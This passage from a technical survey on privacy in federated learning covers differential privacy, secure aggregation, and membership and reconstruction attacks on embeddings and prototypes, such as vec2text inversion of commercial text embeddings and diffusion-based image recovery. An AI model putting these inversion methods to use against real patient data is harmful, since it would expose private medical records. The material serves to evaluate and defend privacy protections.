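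Without such a proof, the node has to allow for the worst case. Suppose all 200 anchors point in the same direction when one patient's record is included, and half of them point the opposite way when it is left out. Removing the record would then change 10,000 of the 19,900 cosines from 1 to −1, a total change of √(10,000 × 4) = 200. This is the largest change possible, and it is the 200 in the table above. Real training is almost certainly far more stable, but a guarantee can't rely on that. The bound grows with the number of anchors and is the same however many patients the node has.

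The node can instead make the training itself private, usually with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the node calculates each record's gradient, clips it to a maximum length C, adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation proportional to C. One record can then change each step only slightly, and the node adds up the privacy loss over all steps.

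The matrix then needs no further noise, because differential privacy survives post-processing. If a procedure's output is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so is anything calculated from that output without looking at the records again. FedPFT's proof uses the same property to justify removing negative variances from the noisy covariance. In Eklund's protocol, a node could train its adapter and low-rank update with DP-SGD and then send similarity matrices for any number of anchors and layers without further privacy loss. Further training in the next round would add to the privacy loss.

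This guarantee, however, is no stronger for the matrix than for the embeddings of the same anchors, or even for the whole local model, because all three have the same ε and δ. The matrix may still leak less in practice. The guarantee also doesn't cover messages that the node calculates directly from its records, such as the aggregation weight based on each patient's closest anchor.

Private training may work poorly in the setting Eklund considers. According to *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* (2024), methods based on DP-SGD usually perform poorly when ε is below 1, when records are few and when classes are unbalanced. Eklund's fracture data were both small and unbalanced.

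### Noise without a guarantee

Adding noise to a prototype doesn't by itself make it differentially private. Wang and colleagues write that earlier defences, including those in the prototype methods FedPCL, FedPLVM and MPFT, typically don't clip individual embeddings or account fully for the privacy loss, and so have no formal guarantee.

Without clipping, one unusual record can overwhelm the noise. Suppose a node averages 20 embeddings into a prototype and adds noise of 0.05 to each entry. If most embeddings have a length near 1 but one unusual scan has a length of 40, that scan moves the prototype by about 2, and the noise is too small to hide it. The privacy guarantee also weakens each time the node sends a new prototype, and without accounting, nobody knows by how much.

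An ε in a paper doesn't always denote a privacy budget. *Covariances for Free* (Goswami, Magistri and colleagues, 2024) presents FedCOF, a method in which nodes send class means and class counts. In one experiment, the nodes add noise to the counts, and ε sets how much. If the noise is Laplace with scale 1/ε, then ε is the privacy budget for a single count. The paper also tries uniform noise, which leaves a count of zero unchanged, so the server can see which classes the node lacks. In both cases the nodes send the class means without noise, so the upload as a whole has no differential privacy guarantee. Accuracy drops only slightly in this experiment, which shows that FedCOF tolerates inexact counts but gives little indication of how much accuracy it would lose with such a guarantee.

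### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation protects the same statistics in a different way. Goswami and colleagues describe a version with pairwise masks. Every pair of nodes agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its message and the other subtracts. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 4, 9 and 2. The first pair's mask is 5, the mask between the first and third hospitals is −3, and the mask between the second and third is 7. The hospitals send

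- 4 + 5 − 3 = 6,
- 9 − 5 + 7 = 11,
- 2 + 3 − 7 = −2.

The server adds these and gets 15, the correct total. If the masks are drawn from a large enough range, the individual messages look random.

Secure aggregation works for any statistic that the server only needs to add up. Class sums, counts and second-moment matrices qualify, as Turazza and colleagues stress for GH-OFL. Anchor similarity matrices also qualify, because the server in Eklund's method averages them. The server could then no longer set each node's weight by comparing that node's matrix with the consensus, but the node could make the comparison itself.

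FedCOF is harder to combine with secure aggregation because its server needs each node's class means, which masking would hide. The server estimates the covariance of a class from how far these means scatter around the overall mean. The variance of an average over n patients is n times smaller than that of single patients, so the server multiplies the scatter by n. With many nodes, class means therefore reveal second-order information even if no node sends a covariance. In Goswami and colleagues' solution, the nodes first obtain the overall class means through secure aggregation, then each calculates its own contribution to the covariance and sends it under a mask. This requires a d-by-d matrix from every node, where d is the number of features. For 100 nodes on CIFAR-100 with 512 features, total traffic would rise from about 6 MB to roughly 110 MB.

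In small federations, Goswami and colleagues improve the estimate by having each node split a class into groups, which may contain as few as two images, and send the mean of each group. The mean of two records has sensitivity R, so differential privacy would require very large noise.

Secure aggregation leaves several leaks open:

- **The total.** The membership tests described earlier still work on it. If only one hospital has any cases of a rare disease, the total for that class is that hospital's own class sum.
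- **Small federations.** As with Eklund's consensus matrix, hospitals that learn the total can subtract their own contributions, so two out of three that cooperate can calculate the third's upload.
- **Changes between rounds.** Suppose the first and second hospitals take part in one round, the second and third in the next, and the first and third in the last. If the encoder and the records stay the same, the server can add the first and last totals, subtract the middle one and halve the result to get the first hospital's upload.

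Combining secure aggregation with differential privacy addresses these leaks and also reduces the noise. For example, five hospitals might have 100 cases each, still with R = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 1/500. If each hospital adds enough noise to protect its own prototype, the average of the five prototypes has noise of 0.033 per entry. Adding noise once to the pooled average of all 500 cases requires only 0.015 per entry.

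For GH-OFL, Turazza and colleagues recommend adding noise to the total rather than at each node. They expect noise added by each node to distort the second moments badly, because the number of entries grows with the square of the number of features. But in their version the server sees the exact total before it adds the noise, so the noise protects patients from whoever receives the finished classifier but not from the server.

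The hospitals can avoid this by dividing the noise among themselves. If each of the five adds noise with 1/√5 of the required standard deviation to its class sum before masking, the total has the full amount of noise and the server never sees an exact figure. If one hospital reveals its share of the noise to the server, the remaining noise has only 89% of the intended standard deviation, so the hospitals should each add slightly more than the minimum.

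### Synthetic embeddings, public prototypes and limits on reconstruction

**Private generators.** Nodes can train a model to produce artificial embeddings instead of releasing statistics. In *FedHypeVAE* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026), each node embeds its images with a frozen public encoder and trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that turns random numbers and a disease label into a plausible embedding. A shared network produces the weights of each node's generator from a short code that stays at the node. Nodes send only clipped and noisy gradients for the shared network. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the server can then generate any number of embeddings without weakening the privacy guarantee.

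Gupta and Sethi tested FedHypeVAE with ten nodes. On 25,211 abdominal CT slices split evenly, a classifier trained with the method reached 81.3% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for an earlier private generator and 73.3% for federated averaging. With an uneven split, balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was 62.1% for FedHypeVAE, 57.6% for the earlier generator and 58.7% for federated averaging. The comparison doesn't include FedHypeVAE without noise, so we can't tell from it how much the noise lowered accuracy.

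The exact privacy guarantee is also unclear, because the experimental settings give ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, while the discussion cites ε of up to 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. After training, the server uses noisy class means and covariances to choose a code that suits all nodes. Releasing those statistics must also count toward the privacy budget.

**Public prototypes.** *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning* proposes choosing a public sample to represent each private class. The released prototype is the embedding of that public sample, so only the choice depends on private data. The exponential mechanism is the standard tool for making such choices privately. For instance, a hospital could score each public X-ray by adding up its similarities to the hospital's pneumonia patients, with each similarity kept between 0 and 1 so that one patient can change a score by at most 1. The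 hospital then picks an X-ray at random, with probability proportional to exp(ε × score/2).

Suppose one public X-ray has an average similarity of 0.8 to the patients and another 0.6. With 50 patients, their scores are 40 and 30, so at ε = 1 the better X-ray is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely to be chosen. With ten patients, the ratio is only 2.7. This mechanism needs no δ and adds no noise to the 512 features, so it suits small classes. But the public collection must contain a good representative, which is least likely for a rare disease.

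A hospital that worries more about reconstruction than membership inference could use a weaker guarantee based on Fisher information, which measures how precisely a noisy message determines an unknown quantity. If a prototype averages n records and each entry has noise with standard deviation s, changing one patient's feature by 1 moves the prototype by only 1/n. So even if an attacker knows all the other records, any unbiased estimate of that feature has a standard deviation of at least n × s.

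With n = 500 and s = 0.015, that error is about 7.4, while a typical entry of an embedding of length 1 is about 0.044. Noise of only 0.0002 would still leave an error of 0.1, more than twice the typical entry. But ε would then be in the hundreds, so the same attacker, given a patient's X-ray, could easily tell whether that patient was in the data. The bound also applies only to estimates without systematic error, and an attacker who knows what chest X-rays usually look like can do better by favouring plausible embeddings.

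## Experiments that reconstruct inputs from embeddings and prototypes

An attacker who has obtained a patient's embedding in one of the ways shown earlier must still reconstruct the X-ray or clinical note from it. This often works in experiments on single embeddings. Reconstruction from prototypes reportedly failed in the tests described below, though some of those tests were too weak to provide much evidence.

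### Two ways to invert an embedding

The trial-and-error search described earlier is an optimisation problem. If E is the encoder and z the target embedding, the attacker looks for the input x that minimises

‖E(x) − z‖² + λ·R(x),

where R penalises implausible inputs, such as images full of pixel noise, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. An attacker who has the encoder's weights can calculate how each pixel affects the distance and adjust all the pixels at once. The search starts afresh for every target.

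The attacker can instead train a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from its embedding. The attacker runs public images through the encoder and trains the decoder on the resulting pairs of embeddings and images. Training takes a lot of computation, but reconstructing each target afterwards takes very little.

An attacker can train a decoder without the encoder's weights, given enough pairs of images and their embeddings. The attacker can collect these pairs by submitting images to an encoder that someone else runs. Some protocols also supply them. In CreamFL, every node sends the server its embeddings of public images that the server also has, but the server receives no private embeddings to decode.

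### Recovering short texts

Vec2text is a decoder for text that also corrects its own guesses. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted it to two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They compared these with GTR-base, an older encoder that anyone can download. The attacker can't see inside the commercial encoders but can embed any text with them. The attack works as follows:

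1. A language model with 220 million parameters, the inverter, turns the target embedding into a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same encoder.
3. A second model of the same size, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the text of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, here up to five times, and stops early if the guess's embedding no longer gets closer to the target.

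Suppose the hidden sentence is "What are the first symptoms of kidney failure in older patients?" and the first guess has "liver" instead of "kidney". The two embeddings will be close but not equal. The corrector has learned from millions of web passages how such differences relate to changes of wording, so it may replace "liver" with "kidney".

Elaasar and Lopes tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts that the attack recovered exactly, apart from differences in capitalization and stray spaces.

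| Text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were user prompts containing words such as "patient" or "diagnosis", not clinical notes. Many followed templates like "What are the symptoms of...", which may explain why the attack did best on these texts. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well a decoder would do without the embedding, so their results don't separate what the embedding revealed from what the decoder had already learned about English. This matters less for exact matches than for near misses, because a language model would be very unlikely to produce a whole 60-character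 sentence without the embedding, while fluent and typical wording can raise a near miss's similarity score.

A stronger attack might recover more than Elaasar and Lopes's, which made at most five corrections and followed only one candidate at a time. They report that the original vec2text attack recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. However, neither attack's recovery rate applies to whole clinical notes, which are usually far longer than 80 characters, because the same number of features would have to describe many more words.

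All the embeddings had been scaled to length 1, so discarding lengths, as federated learning methods based on cosines do, didn't prevent recovery. Training the attack for all three encoders took roughly 773 GPU-hours, which is within reach of a small research group.

### Recovering images from one embedding each

Beitollahi and colleagues attacked individual embeddings of CIFAR-10 images to show why the nodes in FedPFT send Gaussians instead of embeddings. Their attacker has the 50,000 training images and can run any image through the encoder. The attacker decodes each embedding with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by the embedding. The model had memorised training images, and some test images nearly duplicate these, so Beitollahi and colleagues removed the 1,000 test images most similar to a training image and attacked the other 9,000.

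The attacker also has a way to tell which reconstructions to trust. The attacker generates ten images from each embedding and measures how similar they are to one another. If they are very similar, there are probably few different images that match the embedding. The attacker then keeps the 1% of targets whose ten images are most similar.

The table shows results for two encoders, a ResNet-50 and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Higher SSIM and lower LPIPS mean the reconstruction is closer to the original image.

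| Images scored | SSIM, ResNet-50 | SSIM, masked autoencoder | LPIPS, ResNet-50 | LPIPS, masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,000 reconstructions | 0.168 | 0.276 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| The 90 that the attacker selects | 0.358 | 0.579 | 0.297 | 0.191 |
| The 90 closest to the originals | 0.535 | 0.674 | 0.257 | 0.181 |
| No attack: the 90 closest matches among the attacker's own images | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.389 | 0.389 |

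The last row is a demanding baseline because it uses the most similar of 50,000 real images for each target. On SSIM, the attack on ResNet-50 barely beats this baseline even in the best cases, though it does clearly better on LPIPS. The attack on the masked autoencoder beats the baseline on both measures, even for the 90 images that the attacker selected without seeing the originals. A network that learns to rebuild images probably has to retain more of their detail than one that only learns to classify them, so the choice of encoder affects how much an embedding reveals.

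Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding*, drew a much more reassuring conclusion from a similar average score. In their method, nodes with different models translate their embeddings into a common space of 256 numbers and exchange the results to classify an image together. The attacker is one of the nodes. It takes pairs of images and embeddings from the public data used to set up the common space, and trains a decoder on them to minimise the squared error per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square error was between 0.20 and 0.23 and SSIM was below 0.17. They concluded that recovering the input is "not straightforward" and left a fuller analysis of attacks to future work.

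Those errors correspond to a PSNR of about 13 to 14 decibels. Beitollahi and colleagues report an average of 13.5 decibels for ResNet-50, with an SSIM of 0.168. The encoders differ, so the comparison is rough, but the average scores give no reason to think the consensus embeddings are safer.

The experiments differ in their decoders. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs the average of all the images that fit the embedding, while a generator such as a diffusion model picks one of them at random. Picking at random doubles the expected squared error, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. For example, if a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), the averaging decoder outputs grey (0.5), for a squared error of 0.25, while the generator's squared error averages 0.5. The averaging decoder therefore has an advantage on PSNR, although its output is blurry and the generator's is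 sharp and sometimes right. A diffusion model that matches an averaging decoder on PSNR has probably extracted more information from the embedding.

Hashimoto and colleagues also report only averages, apart from eight randomly chosen examples. An average can't show whether a few images are badly exposed, as a few were in the attack on ResNet-50.

They note that no reconstruction clearly revealed even the class of the original image. But the embeddings did contain the class. With pretrained encoders, the cooperating nodes classified CIFAR-10 images from these embeddings with over 90% accuracy when they combined their predictions well. An attacker who wants a diagnosis could therefore train a classifier on the embeddings without reconstructing the image.

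### Recovering images from patch embeddings

Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, usually divide an image into patches and produce many embeddings for it. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines what these embeddings reveal when several computers each run a few layers of such a model and pass the embeddings along. The computers aren't training the model, but a participant who receives another user's embeddings is in much the same position as a server that receives individual embeddings from a hospital. The attacker can't see the weights of the layers that other participants run, and collects pairs of images and embeddings by submitting its own images.

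Luo and colleagues first masked a single patch of an image and found that the resulting change was mostly in the embedding at the same position. An attacker can therefore train one small network to turn each patch embedding separately into a small square of pixels, then assemble the squares and smooth the result.

Reconstructions were much more accurate when the model produced more embeddings per image. Luo and colleagues enlarged images of 64 by 64 pixels to as much as 512 by 512 before submitting them to Qwen 2.5 VL. Enlarging an image adds no information, but it raised the number of embeddings from 4 to 324. On CIFAR-10, the average pixel error at the model's input fell from 0.121 to 0.066, where 1 is the difference between black and white. Across two datasets and three depths in the model, the error fell by 40% to 46%.

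This is less surprising given how many numbers the embeddings contain. The smallest Gemma 3 model in the experiments produced 256 embeddings of 2,560 numbers for each image, or 655,360 numbers, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has only 12,288 values. The federated methods discussed so far pool each record into one embedding, often of 512 numbers. The patch results therefore don't show how well an attacker could invert a pooled embedding, but they suggest that a federated method should avoid sharing a separate embedding for each patch.

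In deeper layers, the information about each patch spreads over many embeddings, and reconstruction gets worse. For these layers, Luo and colleagues built a second attack that uses all the embeddings together to guide a diffusion model. It worked at every depth, but usually recovered only the general content of the image and got the shapes and their arrangement wrong.

Both attacks did worse when trained on images unlike the targets. Beitollahi and colleagues also gave their attacker images from the same dataset as the targets. An attacker with public X-rays from other hospitals would know the right anatomy but might not know the target hospital's scanner, and none of these experiments measures how much that would affect the reconstructions. Vec2text did not need such closely matched data, since its training passages came from different sources than the test texts.

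Luo and colleagues also mention LeakyCLIP and DRAG, two attacks on the embeddings of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions. DRAG requires the encoder's weights, which limits its use against private models, but attackers can download those weights when a federation uses a publicly available encoder.

### Why a matching embedding may not be a recovered input

An optimisation attack meets its objective when E(x) is close to z, but x may still differ from the original input because different inputs can have the same embedding. Suppose an encoder adds up two pixels. If the original is (0.9, 0.1) and the attacker finds (0.5, 0.5), both embeddings are 1 even though each pixel is wrong by 0.4.

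A real encoder leaves much more of the input undetermined. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 values. If a linear encoder reduced it to 512 numbers, the attacker could change the image in at least 49,664 independent directions without affecting its embedding. Real encoders aren't linear, but they also discard most of the fine detail.

A penalty on implausible images, or a generator trained on real ones, rules out most of these alternatives, but the remaining one may still be wrong. If the encoder ignores a healed rib fracture, the patient's X-ray has the same embedding as an otherwise identical X-ray without the fracture, and a generator will probably draw normal ribs because most people have them. The result may look convincing. An experimenter therefore has to compare reconstructions with the originals, and also with what the attacker could have produced without the embedding,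 as Beitollahi and colleagues did in the last row of their results.

Short texts are different because there are far fewer candidates. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2⁷⁰, or 10²¹, plausible sentences of 70 characters. An embedding of 1,536 numbers can distinguish them if the encoder is sensitive enough to their wording. A guess whose embedding almost exactly matches the target's is then good evidence that the guess is right, which is why vec2text can use the distance between embeddings to guide its corrections.

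### Tests on prototypes

A prototype is an average of embeddings, so there may be no single input to recover. An attacker could find an X-ray whose embedding is exactly the example hospital's pneumonia prototype, (2, 2), but it would not be either pneumonia patient's X-ray. If a class has only one record, its prototype is that record's embedding, and every attack described above applies unchanged.

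Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing and Improving Federated Learning with Non-IID Data and Client Dropout*, tested prototypes from their method ReBaFL, in which nodes use shared prototypes to train for classes they don't have. They tried three attacks on CIFAR-10: two kinds of decoder, and a generator adapted from an attack on gradients. The paper shows the resulting images without scores, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks extracted no meaningful information. They give three reasons:

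- **Averaging hides individual images.** This is a good reason here. Nodes in their experiments held 1,000 images from two classes, so a prototype averaged 500 images.
- **Deep networks are hard to invert.** The attacks on ResNet-50 and on multimodal models weaken this argument, since they obtained recognisable images from deep encoders.
- **An embedding contains less information than a gradient.** That may be true, but ReBaFL nodes also send their model updates, so the server doesn't have to rely on the prototypes.

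The paper doesn't report whether the same three attacks could reconstruct an input from a single embedding. Without that check, their failure doesn't show whether the prototypes are safe or the attacks are just weak.

*PROTEAN* (Chennoufi, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines a system in which ten organisations train models together to detect network intrusions. Each class is a type of cyberattack, and each record is a list of network traffic measurements. The attacker controls the server and has each organisation's model. It searches for a record whose embedding matches the organisation's prototype, with no penalty on implausible records. Chennoufi and colleagues compare the result with the average record of the class, using a random guess as the baseline. They conclude that the attack can recover at most a representative of the class, not the data itself.

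However, their score measures distance from the class average, so it could not have shown that a search recovered an individual record. Suppose a class has two records, and one measurement is 0 in the first and 10 in the second. A search that returns 5 gets a perfect score although neither record has that value, while a search that returns 10 recovers a real value but misses the average by 5.

If an attacker finds an input whose embedding matches the prototype, that input isn't necessarily the average record, either. Suppose the encoder replaces negative values with zero, and the two records are −4 and 2. Their embeddings are 0 and 2, so the prototype is 1. The only input with an embedding of 1 is 1, but the average record is −1.

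The FedPFT test is more informative because Beitollahi and colleagues used the diffusion attack that had already worked on individual embeddings. The server drew synthetic embeddings from the Gaussians that the node sent and decoded them into images. For each original, the experimenters searched all the decoded images for the most similar one. The 90 closest matches had an average SSIM of 0.508 for ResNet-50 and 0.497 for the masked autoencoder, compared with 0.500 for the attacker's own images. On this measure, the attacker gained practically nothing from the Gaussians beyond what public images provided.

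Over all 9,000 originals, the closest decoded images had an average SSIM of 0.326 for ResNet-50. This is almost double the 0.168 that the attacker achieved by decoding each image's own embedding, even though the Gaussians contain less information. The score is higher because the experimenters could pick the best match from the whole set, so it must be compared with the baseline.

This test used about 1,000 images per class, so its result may not hold for nodes with few images. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, nodes averaged ten images per class, and uploading 100 Gaussians per class took 1.2 GB, compared with 97 MB for the embeddings themselves. When a Gaussian fits a single image closely, its mean is that image's embedding and its variance is close to zero. A sample from it is nearly the same embedding, which the decoder could then invert.

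The same concern applies to *Federated Class-Incremental Learning with Hierarchical Generative Prototypes* (Salami, Buzzega and colleagues, 2024). Each node sends a mean and a full covariance matrix for every class, along with its learned prompts, which are small additions to a frozen pretrained model. A server that has the frozen model can add a node's prompts to reproduce that node's encoder and generate any number of training pairs. For a class of two records, the mean and covariance determine both embeddings, as shown earlier, and the server could decode each one separately.

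### How far the failures on prototypes generalise

These tests of prototypes and consensus embeddings all come from papers that propose the method being tested. Researchers have less reason to look for the strongest attack on their own method than on someone else's. Elaasar and Lopes, and also Luo and colleagues, had no sharing method to defend, and they found substantial leakage. But they attacked individual or patch-level embeddings, which are easier targets, so the difference in results doesn't show how much the choice of attack mattered.

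Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chennoufi and colleagues tried to combine a prototype with the model update that the same node sends. A server has both, so it could search for a set of images that would have produced the update and whose embeddings average to the prototype. The prototype would rule out some of the sets that fit the update. Such an attack might work for small classes even if neither message is enough by itself.

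For large classes, there is a good mathematical reason to expect an inverted prototype to show only a typical member. Suppose the embeddings of a class scatter around its centre with an average squared distance of σ². The average squared distance from a prototype over n records is then

- σ²(1 − 1/n) to a record in the class average, and
- σ²(1 + 1/n) to a new record of the same class.

In a class of 500 records, outsiders are only 0.4% farther from the prototype than members are, so even a perfect inversion would resemble outsiders almost as much as members. With five records, outsiders are 50% farther away, and with two they are three times as far. A reconstruction that resembles a member of a large class is therefore not evidence that the attacker recovered that member. Membership tests can still work, since they don't need a recognisable picture.

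How sensitive a typical member is depends on what the class contains. The typical pneumonia X-ray over 500 patients reveals little about any of them. But if a hospital's 20 scans of a rare disease all come from one patient, the average summarises that patient and preserves the features that are the same in every scan. In PROTEAN, the class average describes the attacks an organisation has faced. The system shares prototypes so that others can learn about those attacks, but the organisation may consider some of that information confidential.

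## Experiments that measure leakage and accuracy together when prototypes are protected

Noise can hide a patient's contribution to a prototype, but it can also make the prototype useless for training. Wang and colleagues studied both effects in VPDR, a method that adds more noise to some features than to others. They attacked FedProto's prototypes with and without noise, but reported the accuracy of the trained models only with noise. Their accuracy results therefore compare two ways of adding noise without showing how much either one reduces accuracy.

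The experiments covered FedProto and five later prototype methods (FedPCL, FPL, FedPLVM, FedTGP and MPFT) on three image benchmarks. Digits combines four collections of digit images, Office-Caltech has photographs of objects from four sources, and PACS has photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each benchmark had four nodes, one per source. The nodes started from the same frozen vision transformer, trained only small adapters and a classifier, and exchanged prototypes of 512 numbers for 20 rounds. The total privacy budget for the 20 rounds was ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

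### How VPDR clips embeddings and distributes noise

The baseline is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds equal noise to every feature. In VPDR, a node instead does the following in each round:

1. It scores each feature by dividing its variance between classes by its variance within classes. A high score means that the feature separates the classes well.
2. It caps the scores at 0.1, adds random noise to them and selects the 20% of features with the highest noisy scores. Because this selection depends on private records, it uses a tenth of the privacy budget.
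3. It clips the selected features to a length of 0.45R and the others to 0.89R, so that the whole embedding is still no longer than R.
4. It averages the clipped embeddings of each class and adds Gaussian noise, with less noise on the selected features.

With these settings, a selected feature gets 39% less noise than under the baseline, and every other feature gets 72% more. The average squared noise is 2.4 times the baseline's, so the method should help only if it selects the features that matter.

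But the stated settings make the feature selection almost random. For 103 selected features, a cap of 0.1, 20 rounds and a privacy budget of 0.1, the privacy proof requires noise on the scores with a scale of at least 2 × 103 × 0.1 × 20 / 0.1 = 4,120. The scores lie between 0 and 0.1, so they have almost no effect on the ranking. The cap also removes most differences between features, because such a score averages about 1 before capping, even for a feature unrelated to the classes. If the experiments used the prescribed noise, any gain in accuracy must come from something other than the feature scores.

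VPDR also changes local training. The node rescales each embedding z to R·z/(‖z‖ + 0.05R), which brings its length close to R. With R = 10, a length of 2 becomes 8 and a length of 40 becomes 9.9. The node trains the classifier on the rescaled embeddings and also trains it to match the predictions that a slowly updated copy of the classifier makes from the original embeddings. This makes the classifier less likely to cancel the rescaling by enlarging its weights. Clipping then distorts the embeddings less when the node computes its prototypes. The training step uses no privacy budget because the node doesn't release its result.

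### Attack results and accuracy

The table gives the results for FedProto. The attack figures with noise are for equal noise, and the figures for VPDR were within one standard deviation of these in almost every case.

| | Office-Caltech | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership AUC, no noise | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Membership AUC, ε = 2 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Membership AUC, ε = 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
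| Members found at 1% false positives, no noise | 3.0% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Members found at 1% false positives, ε = 1 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Reconstructions that match the right class, no noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reconstructions that match the right class, ε = 1 | 20% | 83% | 54% |
| Accuracy, no noise | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy at ε = 1, equal noise | 90.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
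| Accuracy at ε = 1, VPDR | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5, equal noise | 89.6% | 94.1% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy at ε = 0.5, VPDR | 92.6% | 95.7% | 92.1% |

At ε = 1, VPDR gave all six methods higher average accuracy than equal noise did on all three benchmarks. The gains were 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points on Digits, at least 2 on Office-Caltech, and 1.5 to about 7 on PACS.

The training step alone accounts for much of the accuracy gain. Adding only that step to FedProto with equal noise on the prototypes raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Office-Caltech and 1.3 on PACS, compared with 2.5 and 2.1 for the full method. Uneven noise alone gave 2.2 and 1.3 points, which is hard to explain if features are selected at random. Office-Caltech is small, and one of its sources has only 157 photographs, so a few test images can noticeably change the average.

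Accuracy might stay high under noise because the nodes hardly need the prototypes. Office-Caltech has about 2,500 photographs in ten classes, and the nodes trained on 30% of them, or roughly 20 per class at each node. The formula from the section on differential privacy, adjusted for 20 rounds, gives noise of 2.2R per entry for a class of 20. The noise vector is about 50 times as long as the longest possible prototype, yet FedProto reached 91% accuracy. Halving ε doubles the noise, but lowered FedProto's accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. The nodes had a pretrained model and were tested on their own kind of image, so they might have done as well without sharing anything. Wang and colleagues don't report that baseline either.

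FedPCL appears to depend more on its prototypes. With equal noise, its accuracy fell from 93.8% at ε = 1 to 84.2% at ε = 0.5 on Digits, and from 79.7% to 73.9% on PACS.

Wang and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 among 20 nodes with uneven shares of each class. Smaller values of the parameter α make the shares more uneven. The table shows accuracy at ε = 1, with equal noise before the slash and VPDR after it.

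| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedProto | 42.8% / 44.1% | 82.3% / 85.0% | 96.3% / 96.6% |
| FedPCL | 18.2% / 20.9% | 73.6% / 74.0% | 95.7% / 95.6% |
| FPL | 28.4% / 37.2% | 69.1% / 80.1% | 95.6% / 96.3% |
| FedPLVM | 37.3% / 40.2% | 77.0% / 77.4% | 95.3% / 95.3% |
| FedTGP | 40.7% / 43.0% | 79.9% / 82.5% | 95.5% / 96.4% |
| MPFT | 46.8% / 47.3% | 79.1% / 80.2% | 96.7% / 96.6% |

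Every method scored below 50% at α = 0.1, and FedPCL was not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Noise may have contributed to the low accuracy, since small classes need more of it. But most nodes at that setting have few or no images of many classes, which would reduce accuracy even without noise. VPDR did not always help, and at α = 1 it lowered FedPLVM's accuracy from 87.2% to 82.8%.

### What the membership attack can detect

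The membership attack is the distance test described earlier, run with the node's own encoder on the prototypes from one round. It used up to 800 members and 800 non-members per class. The reported AUC is an average over rounds, so the attacker never combines information from different rounds.

In the idealised setting of the tracing formula, the distance test has an AUC of Φ(√m/n) for m independent features and n records, and the score T has an AUC of Φ(√(m/(2n))). The table compares both predictions with the measured values. The predictions use rough averages of 20 images per class for Office-Caltech and 100 for PACS.

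| Membership AUC without noise | Office-Caltech | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Score T, 512 independent features | above 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Distance, 512 independent features | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Score T, 50 equal directions | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Distance, 50 equal directions | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Measured with distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The measured values are close to what a distance test would achieve if the embeddings varied equally in about 50 directions. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, but if it is roughly right, the score T would reach an AUC of about 0.87 on the same Office-Caltech prototypes. Unprotected prototypes may therefore leak much more than an AUC of 0.67 suggests.

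The Digits result suggests that the attack also picks up leakage from the encoder. Nodes in Digits have more images per class on average than nodes in PACS, so averaging should hide members better, yet the AUC was higher (0.61 against 0.56). FedProto trains each node's encoder to bring members' embeddings close to their class prototypes. With that encoder, members' embeddings may lie closer than non-members' to any point near the class centre, even one computed without them. An attacker who sees only the uploads wouldn't have this encoder. Repeating the attack with prototypes computed from non-members would separate the encoder's leakage from the prototypes'.

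A better test would gain much less when noise is added. Azize and Basu show that Gaussian noise reduces a record's leakage score, m\*, to the fraction of the released average's variance that comes from sampling. For a class of 20 and the noise calculated above, m\* falls from about 26 to 0.0005, so even the best test on one round has an AUC of only 0.51 for a typical record. Larger classes give the same AUC because the noise and each record's influence both shrink in proportion to n. The AUC of 0.55 on Digits at ε = 1 is above this limit, which is further evidence that the encoder contributes to the leakage.

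An attacker could also combine information from several rounds. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies a system that publishes a running average as new batches of records arrive. Subtracting consecutive averages isolates the batch that may contain the target, so the attack doesn't weaken as older records accumulate. VPDR's nodes keep the same records and retrain their encoders, so this subtraction doesn't apply directly. The attacker could still average the prototypes from all 20 rounds to reduce the noise. If the embeddings didn't change between rounds, this would raise the best AUC for a typical record from 0.51 to about 0.53.

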